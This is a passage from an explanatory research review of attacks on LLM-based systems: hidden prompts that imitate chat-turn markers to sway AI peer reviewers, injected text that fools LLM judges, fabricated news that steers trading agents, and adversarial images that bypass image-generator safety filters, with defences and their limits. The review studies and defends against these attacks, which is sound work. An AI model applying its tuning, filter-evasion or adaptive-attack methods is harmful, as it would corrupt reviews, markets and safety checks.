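The wording explains part of the difference. Chat systems use special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins. Collu and colleagues began their hidden text with an imitation of the user's marker, so that the model might treat the text as part of the reviewer's request. They tested this with a hidden instruction to replace certain letters with look-alikes. On two papers, GPT-4o followed the instruction in 90% and 95% of reviews with the marker, and in 0% and 5% without it.

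The prompts from real preprints had no such marker, and they conflicted with the reviewer's request. Reviewers normally ask for strengths and weaknesses, so hidden text telling the model to omit weaknesses contradicts an explicit instruction. The model can follow a request for high scores without refusing any part of what the reviewer asked for. Collu and colleagues offer both the missing marker and the conflict as explanations, but they didn't test the conflict separately. A marker isn't always necessary, since a 155-word prompt from earlier research raised GPT-4o's scores without one, though by less than the tailored versions did.

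What the reviewer asks the model to do may also affect its score. Bonifazi and colleagues told the models to act as rigorous reviewers and apply the conference's usual acceptance rate. Average scores for unaltered papers were between 4.4 and 5.5, well below the 7.9 in the GPT-4o experiment. The models, papers and hidden text also differed, so the two studies can't show how much the stricter request helped. Even with the stricter request, the models' scores for accepted and rejected papers showed no statistically significant difference in 15 of 24 comparisons, while human scores differed in all 24.

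Gemini's apparent resistance may reflect a poor attack, because Collu and colleagues had to guess which markers it recognises and suspect they chose badly. They also found that hiding several model-specific versions of the attack in the same paper helps an author who doesn't know which chatbot the reviewer will use. They tested this with text that imitated an urgent personal message from the user, to make the model abandon the review. It worked every time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and in 43% of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

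In experiments by Collu and colleagues, hidden text was not very successful when translated into another language. Breaking up its words with hyphens or swapping in look-alike letters is enough to defeat a simple keyword search, and the text still worked in 79% of trials, down from 93%.

Other experiments suggest that even simple prompts can succeed. Gharami and colleagues describe a study by Keuper of 1,000 ICLR papers, in which simple instructions in white text strongly raised ratings and sometimes produced perfect acceptance scores. Keuper converted the PDFs to Markdown, a plain-text format, before giving them to the models. The conversion may have helped the instructions work, as converting web pages to plain text did in trials by Khodayari and colleagues.

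A copied prompt is therefore unreliable, but one tuned to the chatbot the reviewer is likely to use has a good chance of working. An author can tune the prompt before submission because anyone can use the popular chatbots.

### Traps set by conference organisers

NeurIPS bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots. To catch reviewers who do, the organisers of its 2026 conference hid instructions in the papers telling any LLM to include certain phrases in its review, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). A review that contains those phrases probably came from a model that read the PDF.

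ICML, another machine-learning conference, did this earlier in the year. Nihar Shah, its scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that the method had identified hundreds of reviewers who broke the rules. The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without full review because of violations of its policy on LLM reviews.

This is some of the best field evidence that the chatbots people used in 2026 still follow hidden text in a PDF. It doesn't show how often they do, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a chatbot without leaving a trace. The instruction was also easy to follow, since adding a phrase doesn't conflict with writing a review, whereas raising the score of a weak paper does.

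In experiments by Collu and colleagues, how reliably a trap worked depended on the model and on what the text asked for. GPT-4o made the requested letter substitutions in 78% of reviews but mentioned an irrelevant theorem in only 35%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did both almost every time on the two papers they tested. The phrases in a trap also need to be unusual. One of the NeurIPS phrases, according to The Transmitter, was "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write without help.

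The traps can also hurt honest authors. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, converted a paper to Word, saw the hidden text, and rejected the paper because he thought the authors had planted it. He withdrew the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers say they have told reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers. A detector for hidden text would also flag every paper that carries a trap, which would make it harder to find authors who cheat.

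### Judges of translations, code and images

Developers also use LLM judges to grade the output of other models. Li and colleagues built a test system called RobustJudge with 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 models. They generated deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and summarising code, checked their poor quality by hand, and measured whether added text could improve the judge's verdict.

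A longer or rewritten answer might deserve a better score, so RobustJudge subtracts any change in quality that a separate measure detects:

iSDR = average of [0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before)]

The factor 0.1 puts a ten-point score on the same scale as the quality measure. In pointwise tests, an attack on a single answer succeeds if this difference is above zero, however small.

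The strongest attack combined several handwritten tricks, including telling the judge to ignore its context and pretending that its task was already complete. On translations, it succeeded in 94.6% of pointwise trials, averaged over four judges. When the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, it failed to choose the reference in 51.1% of cases, about the same as choosing at random. A judge that always chose the answer listed first would fail 50% of the time, so some of these failures could come from position bias.

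Judges were easier to manipulate on open-ended tasks. On average across three attacks, they failed to choose the reference in 74.0% of comparisons for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries, but only about 30% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. The model could matter more than the task. For mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B. Models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage, although reasoning had a large effect on GPT-5 mini in the résumé benchmark.

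The wording of the developer's prompt also affects how easily attacks mislead a judge. Li and colleagues split nine common prompt templates into six components, such as the judge's role, the criteria, and a requirement to explain the verdict. Their program tried alternatives for one component at a time, kept the best version, and repeated the process until nothing improved. The resulting template withstood several attacks better than the existing templates did. Developers can make such changes without access to the model's internals, but a template chosen for its performance against known attacks may do worse against new ones.

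They also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform. Standard attacks had little effect on it, but program-optimised text followed by a long suffix substantially inflated its scores.

Small changes to an image's pixels can mislead a model that judges it, without any added text. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of image judge in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*. The first asks a model whether an image matches a description and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The second splits the description into smaller questions and combines the answers, and the third asks the model for a rating. The researchers' attack alters the pixels to raise the probability of "yes" to simple questions about the image and to move the model's internal representation of it closer to those of high-scoring images. They report that the attack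 inflated quality and safety scores across all three kinds of judge. An attacker could use this to improve a model's place on a leaderboard or get a prohibited image past a safety check.

### Marking off untrusted text

Many developers put the submission between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) tests this defence, called channel separation, on 104 synthetic résumés, 72 of which contain planted instructions. Without a defence, all 72 attacks succeeded. Three filters that removed hidden text, repaired disguised characters and deleted suspicious instructions reduced the success rate to 16.7%. Markers alone reduced it to zero.

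That zero is built into the test as an assumption, because Barach programmed his simulated screener to obey instructions outside the markers and never those inside them. He acknowledges that a hosted model would respect the markers only partially, but argues that separation should still rank ahead of filtering.

RobustJudge's results cast doubt on that ranking for models without special training. In its translation tests on real models, 59.7% of attacks succeeded with no defence.

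| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Honest use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Markers around the submission | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the task after the submission | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Separate LLM as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting the text into different tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |

For the filter and the detector, the last column gives the share of honest submissions they let through, and for the other defences it describes how well the judge's normal scores held up. The detector had the best balance on Li and colleagues' combined measure, but it blocked a third of honest submissions.

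Markers take little effort to add and may help some models, but these tests don't support relying on them alone. They can work better if the model's developer trains it to follow them. StruQ reserves certain markers for the system's designer and trains the model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of the prompt. When Li and colleagues tried StruQ's formatting without its training, attack success fell by an average of only 6.5 percentage points, with larger variation between translation directions. Another method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to give some sources priority over others. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't train it, so it depends on what the provider has done.

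### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these tests use attacks that stay the same after a defence is added. Barach made a limited attempt to model an attacker who knows the filter. His detector caught all 36 planted instructions with familiar wording and 32 of the 36 paraphrases, and the four it missed were all in visible text. He concludes that an attacker has to choose between paraphrasing in visible text, where a recruiter may notice, and hiding the text, which is suspicious whatever it says, but this argument depends on somebody reading the résumé. The detector flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, though with so few, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 9%.

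Attackers do much better when they can test and revise their text. Gharami and colleagues describe experiments by Zhou and others on 100 ICLR submissions and three AI reviewers. Fixed hidden prompts raised scores significantly. Prompts refined with feedback from a substitute reviewer brought scores close to the maximum within a few rounds. A simple detector reduced the success rate until the attack adapted to it.

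In the broadest test in their review, Nasr and others attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules). They used automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and tailored each attack to the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, including some whose developers had reported success rates near zero. They needed a lot of computing power, which an ordinary job applicant is unlikely to pay for to improve one application. A company that sells résumé optimisation could spread the cost over thousands of customers.

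The text models in all of these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may resist the same hidden prompts better, but testing them on those prompts would reveal little about how well they resist an attacker who has adapted to them.

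## False or slanted evidence that the system is built to act on

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The S&P 500 index of large US companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value in the next three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). The tweet contained only the false report, with no instructions to software. In an earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same researchers blame the loss on automated systems that acted on a single unverified headline.

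A false news report can mislead a trading agent without containing any instructions, because the agent is built to act on news. If it reads that a chief executive has been arrested and sells the company's shares, it is doing what its developer intended. Telling the agent to ignore such news would also stop it from reacting to real arrests.

Software that trades on news has become much easier to get since 2013. Robinhood, a US broker, lets customers connect LLM agents to their accounts. According to Wang and Saxena, the company reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026.

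### A trading agent that reads the news

In their October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena built a trading agent and gave it false news. They assumed a weak attacker who can post on sites such as X or Reddit but can't access the agent, doesn't know which model it uses, and can't take over a news agency's account.

The agent is a 130-line program that calls GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, once per decision. The prompt contains the stock's price, some technical indicators (figures calculated from past prices and trading volumes), the agent's cash and current holding, and a block of news. It also includes an instruction to follow the trend by leaning towards buying when the price is above two of its moving averages and towards selling when it is below them. The model returns buy, sell or hold and a number of shares. All trading was simulated on historical data for 15 US stocks, including Apple,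 Exxon Mobil and Nvidia.

For each stock, the researchers recorded the agent's decision based on the ordinary news. They then added one planted item, ran the agent ten more times, and counted a run as a success if the action or the number of shares changed.

In 150 runs without a planted item, the decision never changed, so randomness in the model's output doesn't explain the results. About 95% of the successes changed the action, such as from hold to sell, and the rest changed only the size of the order.

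Wang and Saxena tried five ways of slanting the evidence, with five texts for each, and compared them with planted instructions. This comparison accounted for 6,750 of the study's roughly 10,000 decisions.

| Technique | Example | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | Report of the chief executive's arrest | 79.1% |
| Fabricated indicators | Technical figures that point to a rise | 64.8% |
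| Several apparent sources | Three "sources" with the same message | 61.6% |
| Selected evidence | A few favourable items and nothing else | 52.5% |
| Market mood | Claim that opinion has turned against the stock | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | | **61.7%** |
| **Planted instructions** | Orders to ignore the trading rules | **13.8%** |

Some of the instructions told the agent to misuse tools it didn't have. Without those, the rate for instructions rises to 16.2%. The two groups also overlap, because Wang and Saxena's printed example of selected evidence includes an instruction to consider only the items listed. Leaving out selected evidence would raise the average for false information to about 64%.

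A bigger reason for caution is that the instructions were fixed texts and the agent used one small model. In the résumé benchmark by Mu and colleagues, direct instructions seldom worked on GPT-4o mini but usually worked on GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning. Developers therefore can't assume that an agent that resists planted commands will also resist false news, and such commands may still work well on other trading agents.

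An attacker who changes the decision doesn't always get the trade they wanted. Wang and Saxena tested this in another 990 runs with 22 kinds of false event, from takeover rumours to poor earnings. The decision changed in 543 runs, and in 474 of those (87%) the agent took the action the attacker intended. In most of the others, bad news made the agent cancel a purchase instead of selling.

An attacker who controls the agent's trades also does not necessarily control its profits. When the researchers replayed two months of trading in six stocks, each planted item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. Repeated false bad news left a $10,000 account $309 worse off on average, while repeated false good news left it $1,309 better off, mostly because one of the stocks happened to rise sharply.

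### The wording of a successful report

Two of the 25 false texts changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. One reported the chief executive's arrest, and the other the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue. Neither text named the company, and adding the name made no difference. In a test on three stocks, the attack also succeeded every time with up to 240 other headlines in the feed. Those headlines were general market news, and Wang and Saxena didn't test genuine reports about the same company that contradicted the false one.

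Small changes in wording mattered more. The researchers took a version of the arrest report that always worked and removed either its source (a mention of federal investigators or a trading halt) or its urgency (words such as "BREAKING" or "this morning"). Either change reduced the success rate to 0%. Adding a phrase like "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success by 60% to 80%, while length made little difference. They conclude that the agent responds to outward signs of credibility without verifying the claim.

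The fall to zero comes from one text about one stock, with five runs per version, so other reports may produce different results. A trading halt is also real information for investors, not just a sign that the report is credible. Some models act on a report even when it cites no source. In the September paper, Wang and Saxena gave three newer models an unsourced report that the company was under investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The models sold in 77% to 100% of cases.

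In the October study, texts that named a different company from the one the agent was trading changed only 7% of its decisions.

### What the agent was about to do

The same false report can succeed or fail depending on what a trading agent already plans to do. Fabricated indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena explain that fake indicators can create a reason to trade where there was none, but can't easily outweigh real ones that already favour buying. Fabricated facts worked in both situations, changing 69% of hold decisions and every buy decision.

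The choice of stock mattered more than the choice of technique. False information changed 34% of decisions on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon. Part of this difference comes from the agent's starting decision, which was to hold some stocks and buy others. But each stock had only one starting decision in this test, so the study can't separate the effect of that decision from the effects of other differences between the stocks.

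Cautious trading rules helped in some cases. When the agent was prompted to trade only on very clear trends, false events changed none of its decisions on three stocks it had planned to hold, but they changed 70% of its decisions on two stocks it had planned to buy.

The study's measure of success can also hide an attack's effect. When the agent already owned the stock, the study recorded no successful attacks, but only because the agent was going to sell anyway. A related problem may explain why a false report of an SEC investigation succeeded in only 29% of runs in the October study. An agent that owns no shares often has no decision to change when it reads bad news. In the September study, the models held 300 shares and sold far more often, although the two studies also used different models and prompts.

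### Larger models and other vendors

To see whether a better model would solve the problem, Wang and Saxena repeated five of the strongest attacks with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on five stocks. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

| Model | Fabricated fact | Market mood | Fabricated indicators | Several apparent sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
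| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

(Two of the five texts were fabricated facts, so they count double in the average.)

GPT-4o ignored the fake indicators, apparently because they contradicted the real ones in its prompt. The prompt had nothing to compare a reported arrest with, and fabricated facts like that still worked 93% of the time. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, didn't act on the fabricated facts for the two stocks it didn't hold. For the three it already held, they reversed its decision in 33% to 100% of trials. It also did worse than GPT-4o on the fake indicators, so greater capability didn't reliably help even where the prompt contained contrary evidence. Each figure comes from 15 or 30 runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

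In these tests, the researchers put the planted text at the end of the news, under a label that marked it as adversarial. The label made the tests easier to run but unrealistic. They therefore also took the 12 false events that had worked best on the original agent and placed them at the top of the news as ordinary headlines.

| Model | With the label | As an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
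| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled text. The label and the position of the item both changed, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. The result suggests that the 62% in the main comparison is an underestimate. The rate for planted instructions could also be too low, since the researchers didn't test those without the label.

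### Teams of agents

Developers often divide a trading decision among several LLM agents. Wang and Saxena tested three layouts, each ending with a trader agent that follows the same rules as the single agent.

- In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, which reports to the trader.
- In the star, three analysts look at the company's finances, the technical indicators and the market mood. An aggregator combines their reports for the trader.
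- In the debate, three analysts form their own views and discuss them for two rounds. The trader then reads the whole discussion.

The tests covered eight stocks, with one text for each of the five techniques and 200 attacked runs per layout. A team that hardly ever trades could look resistant without filtering anything, so the researchers compared each team's decisions with both its own normal decisions and the single agent's.

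| Layout | Changed from the single agent's normal decision | Changed from the team's own normal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Star | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Debate | 74.5% | 83.5% |

Debate gave no protection because the analysts came to agree on the false story and the trader acted on their agreement. In the star layout, which prevented the trade, the trader received a hedged summary that weighed the story against other evidence. The false story still appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run of all three layouts.

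The star's low rate may have a drawback that the study doesn't measure. A team that ignored every dramatic report would do just as well in this test, but would fail to sell when a chief executive really had been arrested. The ordinary news led the star to trade only one of the eight stocks, so the tests provide little evidence about the good trades it might miss.

### Other attacks on trading systems

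Researchers have also misled trading software without inventing events. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) describes small changes to a stream of market data, calculated to fool price-prediction models. Wang and Saxena summarise a more recent study by Rizvani and others, who put look-alike letters and hidden clauses into one day's headlines. The altered headlines misled LLMs that rated the mood of the news and lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points.

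According to the same summary, TradeTrap assumes a much stronger attacker, who can interfere with components inside the operator's system, such as its record of trades. *AutoRedTrader* (2026) generates false financial news automatically and improves it using feedback from the agent under attack. Its reported success rate on Bitcoin data is 26.67%. The October study reported 62% for fixed texts, but the two studies used different agents, assets and tests, so these figures don't show which method works better.

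One rewriting method in *AutoRedTrader* prompts a model to strengthen the tone of a news item. The model must not change any number, name or event, or add causes or predictions, so a fact-checker would find nothing false in the result.

### The same figures with a different presentation

Pricing software can also react to the way accurate figures are presented. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated markets in which LLM agents set prices for two or three firms over 300 rounds. Each agent received its costs, the formula for customer demand, and every firm's recent prices. The attacker, a rival firm, could edit how this information reached one agent, perhaps through a price-data supplier. It could write 1.47 as "147 cents", list the firms in another order, or add a sentence of market commentary.

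Lee and Park measured the effect on profits with an index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 when firms earn what economic theory predicts if each sets its best price independently, and 1 when they earn as much as if they set prices together to maximise their joint profit. It is negative when they earn less than under ordinary competition.

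Commentary had the largest effect. When GPT-4o set the prices for two firms, one sentence about a stagnating market and weakening demand lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88. That means the firms' average profit fell from about 29 cents to 1 cent per potential customer in each round, compared with about 22 cents under competition and 34 cents under monopoly. With Gemma-9B, a small model from Google, a profit of about 21 cents became a loss of about 22 cents. In the two-firm simulations, the other firm's price moved 83% to 99% as far as the target's, so an attacker could easily lose money too.

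Reacting to the sentence can be reasonable. Lee and Park prove that a rational agent with a single best price would keep that price if it treated the demand formula as correct and complete and the sentence didn't change its beliefs about anything else that matters. Demand never weakened in the simulation, so the sentence contained no real news about demand, but an agent might reasonably take it as a hint that the formula was out of date or that a rival was about to cut prices. Deleting all market commentary removed most of the effect in these tests, but real commentary can contain useful information, which would also be lost.

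Neutral sentences in the same place had much less effect on the three models tested with them, which suggests that the content of the commentary mattered. The evidence on number formats and the order of firms is weaker. On Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, changing the number format raised the index by 1.28 on average, and changing the order of firms raised it by 0.99. However, the model's index without any attack was −1.19 in one set of runs and +0.79 in another, a bigger difference than either effect. Some of the formats also changed the information itself, for example by rounding prices to one decimal place. Showing prices in words barely changed GPT-4o's index, which went from 0.61 to 0.68.

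### What a filter can learn from the text

Suppose a developer puts a filter in front of the agent to block false reports, and the filter sees only the text. It needs some feature of the wording that is more common in false reports than in true ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report is true, given its wording w:

P(true | w) = P(w | true) × P(true) / [P(w | true) × P(true) + P(w | false) × P(false)]

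P(true) is the prior, the probability before anyone considers the wording. Imagine that 20% of arrest reports from unknown accounts are true. If true and false reports read alike, any given wording has the same probability k in both groups, so

P(true | w) = 0.2k / (0.2k + 0.8k) = 0.2.

The probability that such a report is true stays at 20%, however carefully the filter analyses the text. Among 100 such reports, 80 are false and 20 are true. A filter strict enough to block 90% of the false ones also blocks 90% of the true ones. Eight false reports and two true ones get through, so the share of true reports is still 20%.

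The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after reading = odds before × P(w | true) / P(w | false)

A 20% probability that a report is true is odds of 1 to 4. If a phrase is twice as common in true reports as in false ones, its presence raises the odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. The phrase would have to be 36 times as common in true reports to raise the probability to 90%, and an attacker who discovered it could start using it too.

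Wang and Saxena make a similar argument against filters that check only content. They point out that the source and urgency cues in their best attack also appear in genuine breaking news. But they didn't test whether a classifier could separate true reports from false ones, so they are assuming that the two read alike. Careless fakes probably contain clues. For example, the arrest report never named the company, which should have made it easy to question, but it still worked on every stock.

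Schlichtkrull cites earlier research in which human experts did no better than chance at detecting malicious intent from the surface of a text, and language models imitated a truthful style. He also tested 19 models from 2025 and earlier on 60 imaginary research tasks outside finance. Each model had to decide whether a planted document belonged in a summary for the user. When given no fact-check or warning about the source, the models accepted between 62% and 98% of the documents.

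### Evidence from outside the text

The Bayes calculation changes when the system has evidence that is more likely if the report is true than if it is false, or the reverse. Contradictory data can be such evidence. For example, GPT-4o ignored fake indicators because the real ones were also in its prompt. GPT-5 had the real indicators too but still changed 60% of its decisions. A false report of an arrest is harder to detect this way, because nothing in a table of share prices contradicts it.

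Prior knowledge helps a model with famous hoaxes. In the September study, Wang and Saxena showed four real hoaxes to three models from 2026, each holding 300 shares of a stock. One was a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. The researchers replaced Emulex with the stock the model held, and Obama's name in the 2013 tweet with "the President".

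| Hoax | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek V4 Flash sold | Gemini 3.5 Flash sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White House tweet, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |

When the researchers restored Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently recognised the old tweet without judging whether the claim was plausible, and a model can't identify a new hoax that way.

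Luna was more careful with the White House and Pentagon reports, nearly always replying that they needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex press release and in 77% of cases on the unsourced SEC report. It may have treated news about the company itself as enough reason to sell, though the study didn't test why its caution varied.

An agent can't reliably check a report of an arrest against the share price. The price should fall after a real arrest, but it also falls if other agents believe a false report. Wang and Saxena measured how likely the three models were to buy or sell, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded with those probabilities. The false SEC headline alone lowered the price by 0.1%. With 400 agents in the market, the price fell by about 9.6% on average before recovering.

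The size of that crash depends on the agents acting almost together. In the main simulation, each agent made a decision every four minutes and sold all its shares in one order, and 400 DeepSeek agents caused a fall of 5% or more in every run. When the researchers instead gave each agent its own interval of between one and ten minutes, the same number caused a fall that large in 13% of runs.

A second source helps if it checks the story independently. If a news agency soon confirms 60% of true arrests but only 1% of false ones, its confirmation multiplies the odds that a reported arrest happened by 60, raising the probability from 20% to 94%. If the agency often copies unverified posts and repeats 50% of the false reports, its confirmation raises the probability to only 23%. Several sources quoted in a single post add nothing, because one attacker can write them all. A familiar name isn't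 enough either, since the 2013 tweet came from the Associated Press's real account, and even a valid signature shows only who issued a statement.

An agent may still have good reason to sell on a report that is probably false. Wang and Saxena estimate that shares typically fall 6.5% after news of an SEC investigation. If a report has a 20% chance of being true, selling at once avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 6.5% = 1.3%. If the agent can buy the shares back at a price 1% higher when the report turns out to be false, the expected cost of selling is 0.8 × 1% = 0.8%, so selling is worthwhile.

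When hundreds of agents sell together, selling on a false report can cost more than it saves. In a simulated crash, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 63% of their shares at least 5% below value. At that price, the expected cost of selling on a false report is at least 0.8 × 5% = 4%, three times the loss it could avoid. Limiting how much an agent can trade on one unconfirmed report would reduce that cost, even if the agent can't tell whether the report is true.

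## Images that a model and a person see differently

An altered photograph can show one thing to a person and another to a model. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed several commercial models photos of two watches, a $440 Casio and a $50 watch from an entry-level brand. Every model recommended the Casio. The researchers then made small changes to the pixels in the photo of the $50 watch so that a model would process it much like a picture of a Rolex. Every model switched to recommending the $50 watch, although a person would still see the same watch in the altered photo.

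### How an attacker chooses the changes

To a computer, a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector, or list, of 150,528 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each value is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, which software often rescales to between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed limits the change to each value:

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x₀ is the original image, x is the altered one, and the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value. If ε is 8/255, a value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128.

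Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 150,528 values by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. Random changes would mostly cancel out, but an attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the total in the same direction. The total then moves about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as it typically would with random changes of the same size. Real models are more complicated, but they often behave similarly when the changes to the image are small.

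Most VLMs begin with a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into an embedding, a shorter vector that represents its content. Pictures of similar things get embeddings that point in similar directions. An attacker can therefore choose a target image z and look for a version of the original whose embedding is close to the target's. With several encoders f₁, f₂ and so on, the quantity to increase is

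S(x) = Σₖ sim(fₖ(x), fₖ(z)),

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇S(xₜ))]

- xₜ is the image after t steps.
- ∇S(xₜ) is the gradient, which gives the effect on S of a tiny increase in each value.
- sign keeps only the direction of each effect, up or down.
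- α is the size of the step.
- Π is the projection, which moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

With α at 1/255, a value that starts at 120 and has a positive gradient throughout reaches 128 after eight steps and stays there. Zhang and Peetathawatchai's team ran 15,000 steps per image. (The method is called "descent" because researchers usually write it as reducing an error. Here it increases a similarity.)

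### Why the changes work on closed models

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Google keep secret. Attackers instead compute the changes on public encoders and submit the altered image to the closed model. An attack that still works there is said to transfer. The changes to the watch photo were computed on a group of public CLIP models, which are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings.

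Transfer probably works because models trained on similar pictures learn similar features. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues optimised random noise to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette appeared in the noise, along with fragments of the words. When given this image, Grok 4.2 generated a realistic picture of Musk smoking. The changes evidently carried some of the target's content and weren't just exploiting a quirk of the public encoders.

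Changes to an image can still fit the public encoders too closely to work on other models, so attackers use several encoders and vary the image during the optimisation. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an attack that varied brightness and colour balance at every step succeeded in 85.5% of trials on six commercial models, compared with 67.5% without the variation.

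An August 2026 test used 1,000 pairs of images on each of five newer models, with ε at 16/255. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged the model's descriptions of the altered image and the target sufficiently similar.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

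On the same pairs, the attack succeeded 69.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer GPT and Claude models resisted the attack somewhat better than these older versions, but the newer Gemini model resisted it slightly less well, so upgrading the model doesn't solve the problem.

### Borrowing a model's authority

In a May 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues examine what someone could gain from such images. They call the threat AI authority laundering. The model honestly reports what it perceives, and its reputation adds credibility to a claim or picture that people or filters would otherwise have questioned.

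The threat model has three parties: the model, the attacker, and an observer such as a user or an auditor. The attacker controls the image and sometimes the question. They have full access to public encoders but know nothing about the target model's weights, architecture or system prompt. An attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the attacker's aim and the observer still sees what the attacker wants them to see.

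The study covers four kinds of attack. Narrative manipulation makes a model endorse a false or dangerous claim, and identity manipulation makes it mistake one person for another. Commercial fraud promotes a product or harms a competitor's. The fourth kind gets prohibited pictures past a safety filter. The study tested six models that answer in text (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.2) and three image generators. Most of these models now have successors.

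| Aim | Altered images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Have a photo of a real historical event called fake | 8, each tested five times | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| Have one celebrity identified as another chosen one | 90 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| Have an explicit image redrawn as a cartoon | 100 | 70% to 100%, depending on the generator and target |
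| Have a public figure's photo used for a new picture | 100 | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The four models in the celebrity test failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. The test excluded GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they refuse to identify people in photos.

The image generators rejected all the original explicit images. After the alteration they accepted most of them, and the cartoons they produced still showed the explicit content. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the safety check relies on the embedding, which the alteration has moved towards that of a doll or a teddy bear, while the part that draws the picture uses the visible content.

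For commercial fraud, the study describes individual cases but gives no success rates. In one, OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas looked at a page of smartwatches and recommended a candy watch whose photo the researchers had altered to resemble an Apple Watch.

The researchers chose suitable pairs of images by hand, so the rates don't apply to photos in general. They still regard their results as a lower bound on what attackers can do, because they used a basic method and a real attacker could try many versions in private before posting one. In the celebrity test, hardly any attacks produced the chosen identity when the permitted change was 4/255, and many more did at 16/255 than at 8/255. Even at 8/255, an attentive person can sometimes see the changes.

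### What even full control could not achieve

Zhang and colleagues also consider a hypothetical attacker, the perception oracle, who can make the model see any image while people see a different one. Even this attacker can't make an honest model say whatever the attacker wants. If a user asks Grok who died today, no image will make "Elon Musk" an honest answer, because Grok can look up the news and find no report of his death.

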